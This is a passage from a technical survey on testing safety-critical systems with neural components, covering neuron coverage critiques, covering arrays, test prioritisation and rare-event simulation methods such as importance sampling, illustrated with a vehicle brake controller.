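*DeepXplore* introduced neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. Each neuron in a network turns its inputs into one number. The measure scales these numbers to between 0 and 1 within each layer and counts a neuron as covered if its scaled number exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. With a threshold of 0.75, ten inputs that ran all the code covered between 0.3 and 33 per cent of the neurons.

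Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a six-neuron network in which the same input produces 67 per cent coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17 per cent with a threshold of 0.75.

High neuron coverage can also be easy to reach without testing a system thoroughly. The *DeepXplore* program alters inputs so that several networks disagree about them and new neurons become active. By altering 12 road images, it covered every neuron in three driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds, except those in one type of layer whose neurons are hard to activate.

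Several teams have checked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage reveal more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They used adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong, and counted each successful attack as a defect. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defects, while 33 showed a negative one. In 44 results, higher coverage went with less natural-looking images.

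Other studies had similar results. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found that significant correlations between coverage and faults were rare. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one estimate of how well a network resists attack. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) measured a type of coverage based on MC/DC in 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Sets with more of this coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial examples (a correlation of −0.54).

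*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier work looked more promising because its test generators succeeded by searching for adversarial examples. These exist nearly everywhere in the space of possible inputs, so a search finds them whether or not it raises coverage.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen refinements that researchers have since proposed. NLC, one of the leading ones, scores how widely neurons' outputs vary and how strongly they vary together, without using a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when a team adds tests. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the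 larger set includes both original tests.

The inventors of NLC avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot tell from the score when to stop testing.

Some teams now use language models to diagnose faults in test recordings. The newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), applied seven coverage measures to five language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32 per cent more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. Ren and colleagues conclude that an erroneous input raises coverage mostly because it is new, not because it is wrong. Coverage tracked variety much better, rising with the range of categories in the test set in 30 of 33 configurations.

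Some contrary evidence comes from *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which reports that test sets covering more "critical pathways" through a network also produced more failures. But the method uses failed tests to work out which neurons matter, so a team must find failures before it can apply the measure.

Most of these studies also treat adversarial examples as the faults to find, although deliberate attacks are a minor concern on a test bench. Kim and colleagues argue that errors on ordinary and borderline inputs matter at least as much, and that a set of unusual cases can reveal many faults while covering little. The evidence that neuron coverage predicts faults is therefore weak, but the brake team could still use it to notice when a new batch of recordings closely resembles the old ones.

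### Coverage of the operating domain

Measures based on a network's internals also change whenever someone retrains it. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, recommend combining them with measures that do not depend on how the network works. For the brake, the obvious choice is coverage of the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The team has already described this domain using ten factors with four values each.

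*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) examines the assumption that all situations with the same factor values are equivalent, so that one test can stand for all of them. The paper calls this equivalence "believed" because testers accept it only until a new test contradicts it. In the paper's example, experts assume that a car's camera system will detect any vehicle ahead in daylight, but it misses a white truck in heavy snow. If the engineers accept that no such system could have seen the truck, their categories were too coarse, and they need to add snow as a factor and separate white vehicles from others.

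The same could happen on the brake bench if "snow" turned out to include both packed snow, on which the controller works, and fresh snow, on which it does not. If all earlier runs used packed snow, the team would need another 262,144 runs on fresh snow to cover every full combination of the ten factors, but only four to cover every pair of values.

Testers can measure the coverage of pairs, triples or larger combinations of values in any data set. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 pairs of values. If the bench sets the values at random, a given pair, such as ice with a full load, appears in one run out of 16 on average. The table shows the expected coverage after 50 and after 1,000 random runs.

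| Combinations of | Number possible | Covered by 50 runs | Covered by 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factors | 720 | 96% | 100% |
| 3 factors | 7,680 | 54% | 100% |
| 4 factors | 53,760 | 18% | 98% |
| 6 factors | 860,160 | 1% | 22% |
| All 10 factors | 1,048,576 | 0.005% | 0.1% |

A team could truthfully report 96 per cent coverage or 0.005 per cent for the same 50 runs.

Recordings from everyday driving cover fewer combinations of conditions than random bench runs, because rare conditions seldom coincide. If 2 per cent of trips are on ice, 2 per cent are with a full load and the two are unrelated, only one trip in 2,500 combines them. Other combinations, such as ice on the road at 35 °C, practically never occur, so testers should leave them out of the count.

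Camera images have no predefined list of factors. Kim and colleagues describe a method called input domain coverage, which uses a network to compress each image into a few hidden features and then counts combinations of those features. They report that the resulting measure correlates strongly with fault detection. This is better support than neuron coverage has, although an engineer may not be able to tell what a hidden feature represents.

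### How the number of combinations grows

Each additional factor with four values multiplies the number of possible tests by four. Ten factors give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576 combinations, and twenty give 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. If each run takes one minute, a single test bench would need about two years to cover ten factors and about two million years to cover twenty. Adding equipment helps little, since a hundred benches could cover only three more factors in the same time.

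These figures are for a brake with no faults. If the team also wants to inject each of nine kinds of fault, it needs ten runs for every combination instead of one.

Cheng and Yan point out that a description of driving conditions can easily reach 50 categories. Even if each category had only two values, covering every combination would take 2⁵⁰ tests, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

### Covering arrays

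Testers can avoid most of this growth by covering only small combinations of factor values. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. The following four tests form an array of strength two for three factors with two values each.

| Run | Load | Road | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Dry | Cold |
| 2 | Light | Icy | Hot |
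| 3 | Heavy | Dry | Hot |
| 4 | Heavy | Icy | Cold |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values, so the array covers every pair with four of the eight possible runs. These runs would reveal a failure that occurs whenever the brake is hot and the road is icy, but would miss one that also requires a heavy load, because no run in the table combines all three values.

The saving comes from the fact that one run covers many small combinations at once. A run with ten factors contains 45 pairs. On average, a randomly chosen run covers one sixteenth of the pairs that are still missing, so there is always at least one possible run that covers that many or more. If the team picks such a run every time, the number of missing pairs after N runs is at most

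720 × (15/16)ᴺ.

This falls below 1 after 102 runs, and the number of missing pairs must be whole, so none can be missing by then. With twenty factors, there are 3,040 pairs of values instead of 720, but the same calculation gives only 125 runs. In general, about 4ᵗ × ln(M) runs are enough, where M is the number of combinations to cover and ln is the natural logarithm. The number of runs therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of factors.

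The number of runs an array needs depends mainly on its strength, t. Any t factors have 4ᵗ combinations of values, and each run contains only one of them, so an array needs at least 4ᵗ runs. The table gives this minimum and the number of runs that is always enough according to the calculation above.

| Combinations of | Minimum | Enough for 10 factors | Enough for 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 factors | 16 | 102 | 125 |
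| 3 factors | 64 | 569 | 712 |
| 4 factors | 256 | 2,783 | 3,585 |
| 6 factors | 4,096 | about 56,000 | about 77,300 |
| All factors | – | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |

Software for building covering arrays usually finds smaller ones than those in the table. Even at the size listed there, a single bench taking one minute per run could cover all combinations of six out of twenty factors in 54 days.

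### What grows exponentially and what does not

Afifi and colleagues cite a paper on satellite networks as evidence that the number of required tests grows exponentially. However, that paper, *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), states only that adding agents, in this case satellites, "exponentially increases the number of tests that might be conducted". It later explains that the number of tests in a covering array grows only logarithmically with the number of factors, and recommends such methods to prevent exponential growth.

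Lanus and colleagues' paper is conceptual and uses an imagined satellite network to show how to plan tests. It does not measure either kind of growth, but both statements follow from arithmetic. Suppose each satellite has five factors with four values each. Going from two satellites to four raises the number of possible tests from one million to 1.1 trillion, but the number of runs guaranteed to cover all pairs rises only from 102 to 125.

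The growth becomes exponential again if larger networks fail in more complicated ways. If a failure occurs only when every satellite is in a particular state, the strength of the array has to rise with the number of satellites. Lanus and colleagues also accept that tests of a complete system are expensive. They suggest testing small components exhaustively, using covering arrays when joining them, and choosing the few tests of the whole system based on earlier results.

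### How many factors does a failure need?

Whether a covering array is good enough depends on how many factors must coincide to cause a failure. *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) summarises studies of ordinary software by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) from 1999 to 2004. In these studies, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the example of a program that fails only if the altitude is 0 and a volume is below 2.2. Testing all pairs of values could reveal this fault if the testers chose suitable values.

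Testing pairs of conditions is not enough for a safety-critical system, though. Earlier studies estimated that testing pairs would reveal between 50 and 97 per cent of software faults. When NIST reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls, it found one error that occurred only when four conditions held at once: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery had a particular status.

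NIST's *Combinatorial testing* adds that no failure in its data involved more than six factors. NIST therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", though it qualifies this with "within reason". In multiple studies, such tests found every fault that exhaustive testing did. But *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes the data from six studies as "certainly not conclusive".

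Testing six-way instead of four-way combinations can add weeks on a test bench. For the ten brake factors, an array covering four-way combinations needs at most 2,783 runs, or about two days at one minute each. An array covering six-way combinations may need 56,000 runs, or 39 days. The evidence is also limited to software. A brake can fail because of a worn seal, and there is no reason to expect the number of conditions that must coincide for such a failure to follow the same pattern.

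### Do these findings apply to learned components?

Failures probably involve few factors because of how people write programs. Programmers seldom check more than a few variables in the condition of an "if" statement, so a fault in that condition depends on only a few factors. In a sample of 7,685 such conditions from avionics software, the number of variables per condition followed roughly the same distribution as the number of factors per failure.

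This reasoning does not apply to neural networks. A network's output usually depends on all its inputs together, and a brake-fault detector could have thousands of measurements as inputs. Adversarial examples show that tiny changes to many inputs can make a network fail, even if none of the changes would matter alone. NIST's data came from conventional software such as browsers, servers and databases, so it provides no direct evidence of how many factors are involved in a network's failures.

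Some failures of learned components can still have a simple description. The failure that Cheng and Yan imagine needs only snow and a white vehicle, and a test of all pairs would include that combination if somebody had listed both factors. The success of input domain coverage also suggests that combinations of a few features are informative. It would help if researchers analysed a large collection of failures from learned components as NIST analysed software faults.

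One successful test is also weaker evidence for a network than for ordinary software. Ordinary software normally takes the same path when given the same inputs, so a single test can establish how it handles a combination of exact values. But two recordings of a heavy car on ice differ in noise and timing, and a network may classify one correctly and the other wrongly. Demonstrating 99 per cent accuracy for a combination takes 299 correct answers out of 299. If the team wants this for every combination, the smallest conceivable array for pairs grows from 16 runs to 4,784. For six-way combinations, the minimum rises from 4,096 to about 1.2 million, which is more runs than it would take to try every full combination of the ten factors once.

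The NIST findings are therefore a reasonable guide to testing the brake controller's own code, but a poor basis for deciding how many recordings its fault detector needs.

### Deciding which tests to run first

Even a reduced set of tests may take too long to finish before a deadline. Arrieta (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of White-Box and Black-Box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, notes that tests of machines with built-in software take a long time to run, and that teams repeat them on the model, the software and the real hardware. Test prioritisation orders the tests so that those most likely to fail run first.

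Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing Prioritization*, propose prioritizing tests with data that car manufacturers already have. These requirements, design models, test results and fault reports are usually scattered across departments and suppliers. Their tool would analyse these records and suggest which existing HIL tests to run first, or which to develop if none exists for a risky function.

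If 10 of 1,000 tests would fail, running them in random order reveals the first failure after about 91 tests on average. A ranking that places all ten somewhere among the first 100 reduces that to about nine, so the engineers can start on the repair much earlier.

Machine learning may not be the best way to rank tests. In *DANTE*, Reale, Di Nitto and colleagues cite recent evidence from general software development that simple rules often do better, such as starting with tests that failed recently or that run quickly. Learned rankings take substantial resources to train and suffer from distribution shift, as fault detectors do on new machines. A manufacturer should therefore compare a learned ranking with the rule of running recently failed tests first before adopting it for brake tests.

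Prioritisation does not increase what a complete set of tests covers. If the team runs out of time and skips the last 300 tests, it loses coverage of conditions that have caused little trouble so far. A ranking based on past faults also tends to favour functions that the team has already tested heavily, because most of the known faults were found there. Reserving some bench time for randomly chosen tests would let the team check whether low-ranked tests find faults too.

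### What covering arrays miss

Covering arrays work with a fixed list of values, so testers have to reduce every continuous quantity to a few values. If they test brake temperatures of 50, 200, 350 and 500 °C, they will miss a fault that occurs only between 410 and 430 °C, however many combinations they cover. More values help but require many more runs. With eight values per factor instead of four, an array that covers all pairs needs at least 64 runs instead of 16, and one that covers all six-way combinations needs at least 262,144 instead of 4,096.

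For conventional control software, engineers can often choose the levels by finding where its decisions change. Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021) give the example of a driverless freight train's controller in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*. The train's position and speed can take any value within a range, but the controller has only three commands for the engine: accelerate, coast or brake. The commands change at known limits, such as a maximum speed of 22 metres per second or a confidence of 0.9 in the train's position. Engineers can therefore divide the inputs into a finite number of classes, within each of which the controller should behave the same way.

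They then describe the controller as a set of states with transitions between them, generate sequences of input classes that exercise these transitions, and choose one concrete value from each class. Under certain assumptions, every faulty version of the program fails at least one of these tests. Engineers with access to the source code can check the assumptions, which limit how many internal states the program has and what kinds of mistake it can contain. A neural network has no written limits to start from. Cheng and Yan warn that inputs in the same class may not produce similar behaviour, and they split a class only after a test has shown that it needs splitting.

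The tests for the train also account for earlier events, which an ordinary covering array does not. The array sets each factor once per run, but a car may brake on dry asphalt, cross a patch of ice and return to asphalt within a few seconds. If road grip can take one of four values in each second of a ten-second stop, this factor alone has 1,048,576 possible sequences, as many as there are combinations of all ten brake factors.

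Sequence covering arrays deal with part of this problem. They are sets of tests in which every possible order of any t events occurs in at least one test. Ten events have about 3.6 million complete orders, but two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. These arrays do not cover how much time passes between events, so a test with the right events in the right order can still be too short to reveal a delayed effect, such as the jerking that Abboush and colleagues saw only after 75 seconds.

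The hardest gaps to close come from factors that nobody has listed. Lanus and colleagues state that testers must know the relevant factors before they can build an array of tests. Ferreira and colleagues write that planned tests cover only some of the faults in automotive software, and that the others are linked to unforeseen operating conditions, interactions with other parts of the vehicle or wear. Searching a simulation for failures can reveal surprising combinations of conditions, but only of those that the simulation includes.

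The ten brake factors include tyre wear but not tyre type. If the bench always simulates summer tyres, the team can cover 100 per cent of the pairs of values without testing winter tyres. If the team then adds tyre type as an eleventh factor with four values, the same runs cover only 86 per cent of the pairs.

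## Can simulation find rare failures at an affordable cost?

Covering arrays use a fixed list of values. A simulator can also draw conditions at random, or search for the ones that make a system fail, without endangering anyone. An HIL bench can run no faster than the real control unit, so these searches usually run in pure simulation, where many computers can work at once. But a well-designed system rarely fails in simulation either.

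### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest method is Monte Carlo simulation. Engineers draw the conditions of each run at random, with the frequencies they expect in real use, and count the failures. If the system fails with probability p per run, the relative variance of the estimate after N runs is (1 − p)/(pN), as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) notes. The square root of this is the typical relative error, e. For a small p, the number of runs needed is therefore about

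N = 1/(p e²).

Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 10 per cent takes 100 million simulation runs, or about three years at one second each. A hundred computers could finish in 12 days. They would need about four times as long to give 95 per cent confidence that the estimate is within 10 per cent of the true value.

The brake target is far lower. If a car brakes 100 times an hour, one dangerous failure in 100 million hours is one in 10 billion stops. Estimating that rate to within 10 per cent would take 32,000 years of computing at one second per stop. Using the zero-failure bound to show only that the rate is below the target takes 30 billion stops without a failure. A thousand computers would need almost a year for that, and would have to start again if the software changed.

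A simulation with too few runs usually produces no failures, so the estimated failure probability is zero. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives the example of a structure with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. The simulation was repeated 30 times at each of several sizes, and at the small sizes most repetitions contained no failures. Every repetition contained at least one failure only when the size reached 256,000 runs. The average was then 3.7 failures per repetition, which still leaves a typical error of about 50 per cent in the estimated probability.

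### Three tasks

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three uses of a simulator. Engineers may want to find any failure, which researchers call falsification; to find the most likely failure, because it is usually the most urgent to repair; or to estimate the probability that the system fails.

For the brake, falsification needs only the simulator. The other two tasks also need a model of how often each load, road surface and temperature occurs in real driving. Without one, a search may return a very unlikely failure, such as one that requires a worn tyre, a nearly flat battery and a sudden swerve on ice all at once.

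An estimate of the failure probability is the hardest of the three to obtain. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that producing this estimate also provides the other two, because engineers collect failures and their likelihoods in the process. But a list of failures, however long, does not show how often the system will fail.

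### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in real use. The engineers choose another distribution, q(x), called the proposal, under which dangerous conditions are common. They run the simulator on N conditions drawn from q and give each run the weight w(x) = f(x)/q(x). The estimate of the failure probability is

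(1/N) × (the sum of w(x) over all runs that failed).

Suppose the brake fails only on ice with a full load, and that it fails in one out of 400 such stops. If the two conditions are independent, they occur together in one stop in 2,500 at the frequencies assumed earlier, so the overall failure probability is one in a million. Engineers could simulate only these stops and give each failure a weight of 1/2,500. In 40,000 runs they would expect 100 failures, which gives an estimate of 100 × (1/2,500)/40,000, or one in a million, with a typical error of 10 per cent. This would cut the computing time from three years to 11 hours.

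In this example the engineers already knew where the failures were. The ideal proposal distribution would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real frequency, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability that the simulations are meant to estimate. The cross-entropy method approximates this distribution in stages. It runs a batch of simulations, picks those that came closest to a failure, shifts the proposal towards them, and repeats with a stricter threshold for closeness.

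*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) applies this approach to an automatic braking system. A simulated car follows another at 70 km/h. When the car in front brakes, a camera-based detector has to notice it in time. A crash happens only if the detector misses that car in many consecutive images. The table compares three ways of sampling these misses.

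| Proposal | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain simulation) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector misses half of all images | 100 | 77 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half of all images | 1,000 | 748 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned in ten stages | 100 | 52 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The second proposal caused the most crashes but gave by far the worst estimates. It made the detector miss cars at every distance, including many misses that had nothing to do with the crash, so its crashes were about 10⁶⁹ times less likely in real use than those from the learned proposal. The learned proposal left the detector almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered its accuracy only when the cars were close. Learning this proposal took another 1,000 runs. The resulting estimate is still rough, with a standard error about three quarters as large as the estimate itself, and checking it would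 take impractically many plain runs.

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) chose failures just common enough to check. In their method, a neural network proposes a disturbance at each time step based on the system's current state, and the weight of a run is the product of the ratios f/q over its steps. This matters because a run can involve many random numbers. Their simulated F-16 fighter, which has to pull up automatically before it hits the ground, has six disturbances in each of 200 steps, or 1,200 numbers per run.

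They gave every method 50,000 runs, repeated this ten times and compared the results with an estimate from ten million plain runs.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Error, plain simulation | Error, cross-entropy method | Error, state-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a crosswalk | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
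| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

For the F-16, plain simulation would need about 1.5 million runs to reach an error of 10 per cent, so the number of runs falls roughly thirtyfold. The 6 per cent figure for the pendulum is only rough, because ten million plain runs contain only about 196 pendulum failures, which makes the reference value itself uncertain by about 7 per cent.

### Adaptive stress testing

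Adaptive stress testing addresses the second task, finding the most likely failure. At each step of a simulation, a search program chooses a disturbance, such as a sensor error or the acceleration of a pedestrian who is crossing the road. The program earns a reward for bringing the system closer to a failure and pays a penalty for disturbances that are improbable in real use. Over many simulations, a learning algorithm works out which disturbances earn the most. In the simplest version that Corso and colleagues describe, the program looks for the disturbances x that minimise

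c(x) − λf(x),

where c(x) measures how safe the run stayed, for example the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, and λ sets how much likelihood counts. With λ at zero, the program may find a pedestrian who sprints into the side of the car. A higher λ steers it towards one who hesitates and then steps off the kerb.

A graded measure such as distance lets the search learn from near misses. A learning algorithm that is told only whether the car crashed can fail to improve. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes training a network to control the eight vehicles nearest a self-driving car so as to make it crash, with a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost every moment it learned from had no bearing on a crash. When the team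 discarded those moments, 99.3 per cent of the total, the network learned to cause crashes. This experiment was pure falsification, since the reward did not depend on how likely the other drivers' behaviour was.

Delecki and colleagues criticise both kinds of search for tending to settle on a single failure. The likelihood of the worst case is also a poor measure of the overall risk. If a brake has one most likely failure and a thousand others that are each half as likely, the others together are 500 times as likely as the one the search finds.

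### Traffic trained to test a car

Feng and colleagues then used the same learning method for the third task. In their simulator, the surrounding vehicles mostly behave as drivers did in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability the network has learned, and the researchers give every crash an importance-sampling weight.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.2 of every 1,000 tests, compared with 1.6 of every 10 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Estimating its real crash rate to within 30 per cent took about 91,000 tests of 400 metres each instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. At a busy roundabout, it took 3,760 tests instead of 8.91 million.

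These counts appear to exclude the simulations needed to train the traffic. But when the team tested a second driving system in the traffic trained on the first, without retraining, they still needed only about a thousandth of the usual number of tests. A manufacturer could therefore train the traffic once and reuse it for several versions of its software, provided the versions fail in similar ways.

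### Surrogate models

When a single run takes minutes or hours, engineers can fit a surrogate model to a few hundred runs and search that for failures instead. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions lead to similar outcomes. It predicts the outcome under untested conditions and gives a measure of uncertainty that grows with distance from the completed runs.

Moss and colleagues use both numbers to decide what to simulate next. In each round, they add three runs: one where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain, one on the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and one inside the predicted failure region. All three choices also favour conditions that are likely in real use. They refit the surrogate after each round. After the last round, they estimate the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate, which takes almost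 no computation per point.

One study tested its sampling method on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft, using pictures from a flight simulator. The two inputs were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs, whereas the same number of plain simulation runs would have produced about six misses. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58 per cent after about 400 runs. Plain simulation would need some 17,000 runs to estimate this to within 10 per cent. The true failure probability is unknown, so the accuracy of the new estimate is too. On three mathematical test problems with known answers, the method was within 1 per cent after 999 runs.

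This problem is much easier than the brake problem because it has only two inputs and a failure rate of 0.58 per cent is not rare. The usual way of fitting a Gaussian process exactly involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every run, so the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. If fitting 1,000 runs takes one second, fitting 10,000 takes about 17 minutes and fitting 100,000 takes about 12 days. Refitting after every round multiplies that time.

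Surrogates are also harder to search when there are more inputs. Moss and colleagues evaluated theirs on a grid of 500 by 500 points. The same grid for the ten brake factors would have about 10²⁷ points, too many even for a fast model. For such cases, Moss and colleagues suggest adaptive sampling. *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) instead reduces the number of dimensions by looking for a few combinations of inputs that account for most of the change in the outcome. Neither approach helps much if a failure occupies a very small region. Like a covering array, a surrogate can miss a brake fault that occurs only between 410 and 430 °C.

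### Recent methods and generated scenarios

Other methods split a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. A car might first come within ten metres of an obstacle, then within five, then within one. If a one-in-a-million failure can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, then 5,400 independent runs per step, or 32,400 in all, would be enough to estimate the failure's probability with an error of 10 per cent. In practice, each step starts from copies of the runs that completed the previous step. These copies resemble each other, so more runs are needed.

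*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), one of the stronger recent results, uses several proposals at once to cover several failure regions. It reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000, and its advantage over two older methods grew as failures became rarer. The brake target of one in 10 billion stops is still 100,000 times lower than the smallest of those probabilities.

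Most research on testing driving software that runs as a single neural network focuses on finding failures. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) searched for work on the two problems that engineers at a large car company ranked highest, which were how to test such software and how to argue that the testing is complete. Of 17 relevant papers, 16 proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios and only one dealt with completeness. Eight of the 16 mainly used search methods, four used reinforcement learning, two used generative models, and two made small input changes designed to cause failures.

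Engineers can also ask a language model to write scenarios, for example from accident reports. This is promising for falsification because it may turn up conditions that nobody had listed, such as a mattress falling off a trailer. It does not give a failure probability, because importance sampling requires q(x), and it is hard to calculate how likely a language model was to produce a given scenario. Ten crashes in 100 generated scenarios could mean that the car is dangerous or that the model tends to write extreme scenarios. Engineers could still use each crash as a starting point for a sampler whose probabilities they know.

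### Missing a failure region

All these methods save runs by concentrating on certain conditions. If the brake can also fail under quite different conditions, the estimate will be too low, and the usual measure of its precision will not reveal this.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a simple case that can be applied to the brake. Suppose the sideways drift of a braking car follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The car leaves its lane if it drifts more than 4 to the right or more than 3.6 to the left. The probability is 3.2 in 100,000 on the right and 15.9 in 100,000 on the left, a total of 19.1 in 100,000. A sampler that has found only the failures on the right draws its runs from a normal distribution centred on 4. After 10,000 runs, its estimate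 is about 3.2 in 100,000 with an apparent error of 2 per cent, although the true risk is six times as high.

Importance sampling is still unbiased here, meaning that the average over infinitely many runs would be right. But only about one run in 70 trillion would land in the failure region on the left, with a weight in the billions, and until one does, nothing in the results looks wrong.

The same error occurs with real samplers. In Delecki's pendulum test, the cross-entropy method found falls in only one of the two directions. Its estimates averaged 54 per cent below the true value and varied by only about 5 percentage points between repetitions. Plain simulation was also far off on average, but its results varied enough to show that they were unreliable. Feng and colleagues found another version of the error when they trained the network on traffic it was controlling. The number of crashes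 rose throughout training, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate of the crash rate was too low.

Finding many failures is a poor sign that a method estimates the failure probability accurately. Moss and colleagues showed this by switching off parts of their method on a test problem with two failure regions, using 90 runs each time. When all the runs targeted predicted failures, 71 per cent of them failed and the estimate was off by 22 per cent. When all the runs targeted conditions where the prediction was uncertain, 4 per cent failed and the estimate was off by 4 per cent.

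A simple precaution is to draw half of the runs from ordinary driving. In the icy-road example, this raises the number of runs from 40,000 to 80,000. If none of the 40,000 ordinary runs fails, the zero-failure bound limits the probability of any other kind of failure to 7.5 in 100,000. That rules out a large oversight, but an undiscovered failure could still be 75 times as likely as the one the engineers found.

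### Upper bounds with a guarantee

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is the shorter paper that introduced the method of Arief, Bai and colleagues. The method produces an upper bound on the failure probability that accounts for every failure region, instead of a precise estimate. It first collects examples of safe and failed runs with any sampler and trains a neural network to separate the two. It then widens the region that the network classifies as dangerous until it is certain to contain every real failure. Finally, it finds the most likely point in each part of this region and samples around all of these points.

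The certainty in the second step depends on assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if certain conditions cause a failure, all more extreme conditions do too. Any conditions milder than ones that proved safe must then be safe, and the method treats all others as potentially dangerous.

In a test problem with two failure regions, a simple cross-entropy sampler found only one, and its estimate of the failure probability was about 50 per cent too low, despite an apparent error below 5 per cent. A splitting method's estimate was 30 to 40 per cent too low. The new bounds contained the true value, even though the training examples came from the sampler that had missed a region. A second test simulated one car following another for 60 seconds. According to the paper's estimate, 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, could show whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million,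 compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

The assumption is plausible for stopping distance, which grows with speed and load and shrinks with grip. It is wrong for the fault between 410 and 430 °C, because the brake works again above that range. Software errors often follow the same pattern, so this kind of guarantee suits the brake's physics better than its code.

The bounds can also be too cautious to be useful. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, measured how often a traffic-sign classifier misread signs after random noise was added to the images. The guaranteed method's estimate was 14 times too high, and an improved version's was 9.5 times too high. Under the first method, a classifier would have failed even if its true error rate were a tenth of the permitted rate. Without the guarantee, their method came within 2 per cent of the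 reference value and needed 419,000 runs instead of 18.2 million. That close agreement may be partly luck, because the reference values come, according to the paper, from a million plain runs, which would contain only about two errors at the estimated rate of two in a million.

The method had to leave out some failure regions for the sign images because there were so many inputs, although it was designed to cover them all. Finding 100 of the points around which it samples took 72 hours, and the team stopped there although many more existed.

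A related weakness is that, with few simulations, it is hard to know how much to trust an importance-sampling estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of runs.

### When the simulator is wrong

More runs make an estimate more precise only for the simulated system. If the tyre model has too little grip on wet asphalt, the search will find crashes that could not happen on a road, and if it has too much, the search will miss real ones. Such modelling errors tend to affect a search for failures more than random simulation, because the search moves towards extreme conditions, where engineers have the fewest measurements to check the simulator against.

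Small differences between a simulator and reality matter more the rarer the failure. Suppose a simulator gives a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 a standard deviation of 1 when the real one is 1.1. If the system fails when the quantity exceeds 4, the real failure rate is about four times the simulated one. If it fails above 6, the real rate is about 25 times the simulated one.

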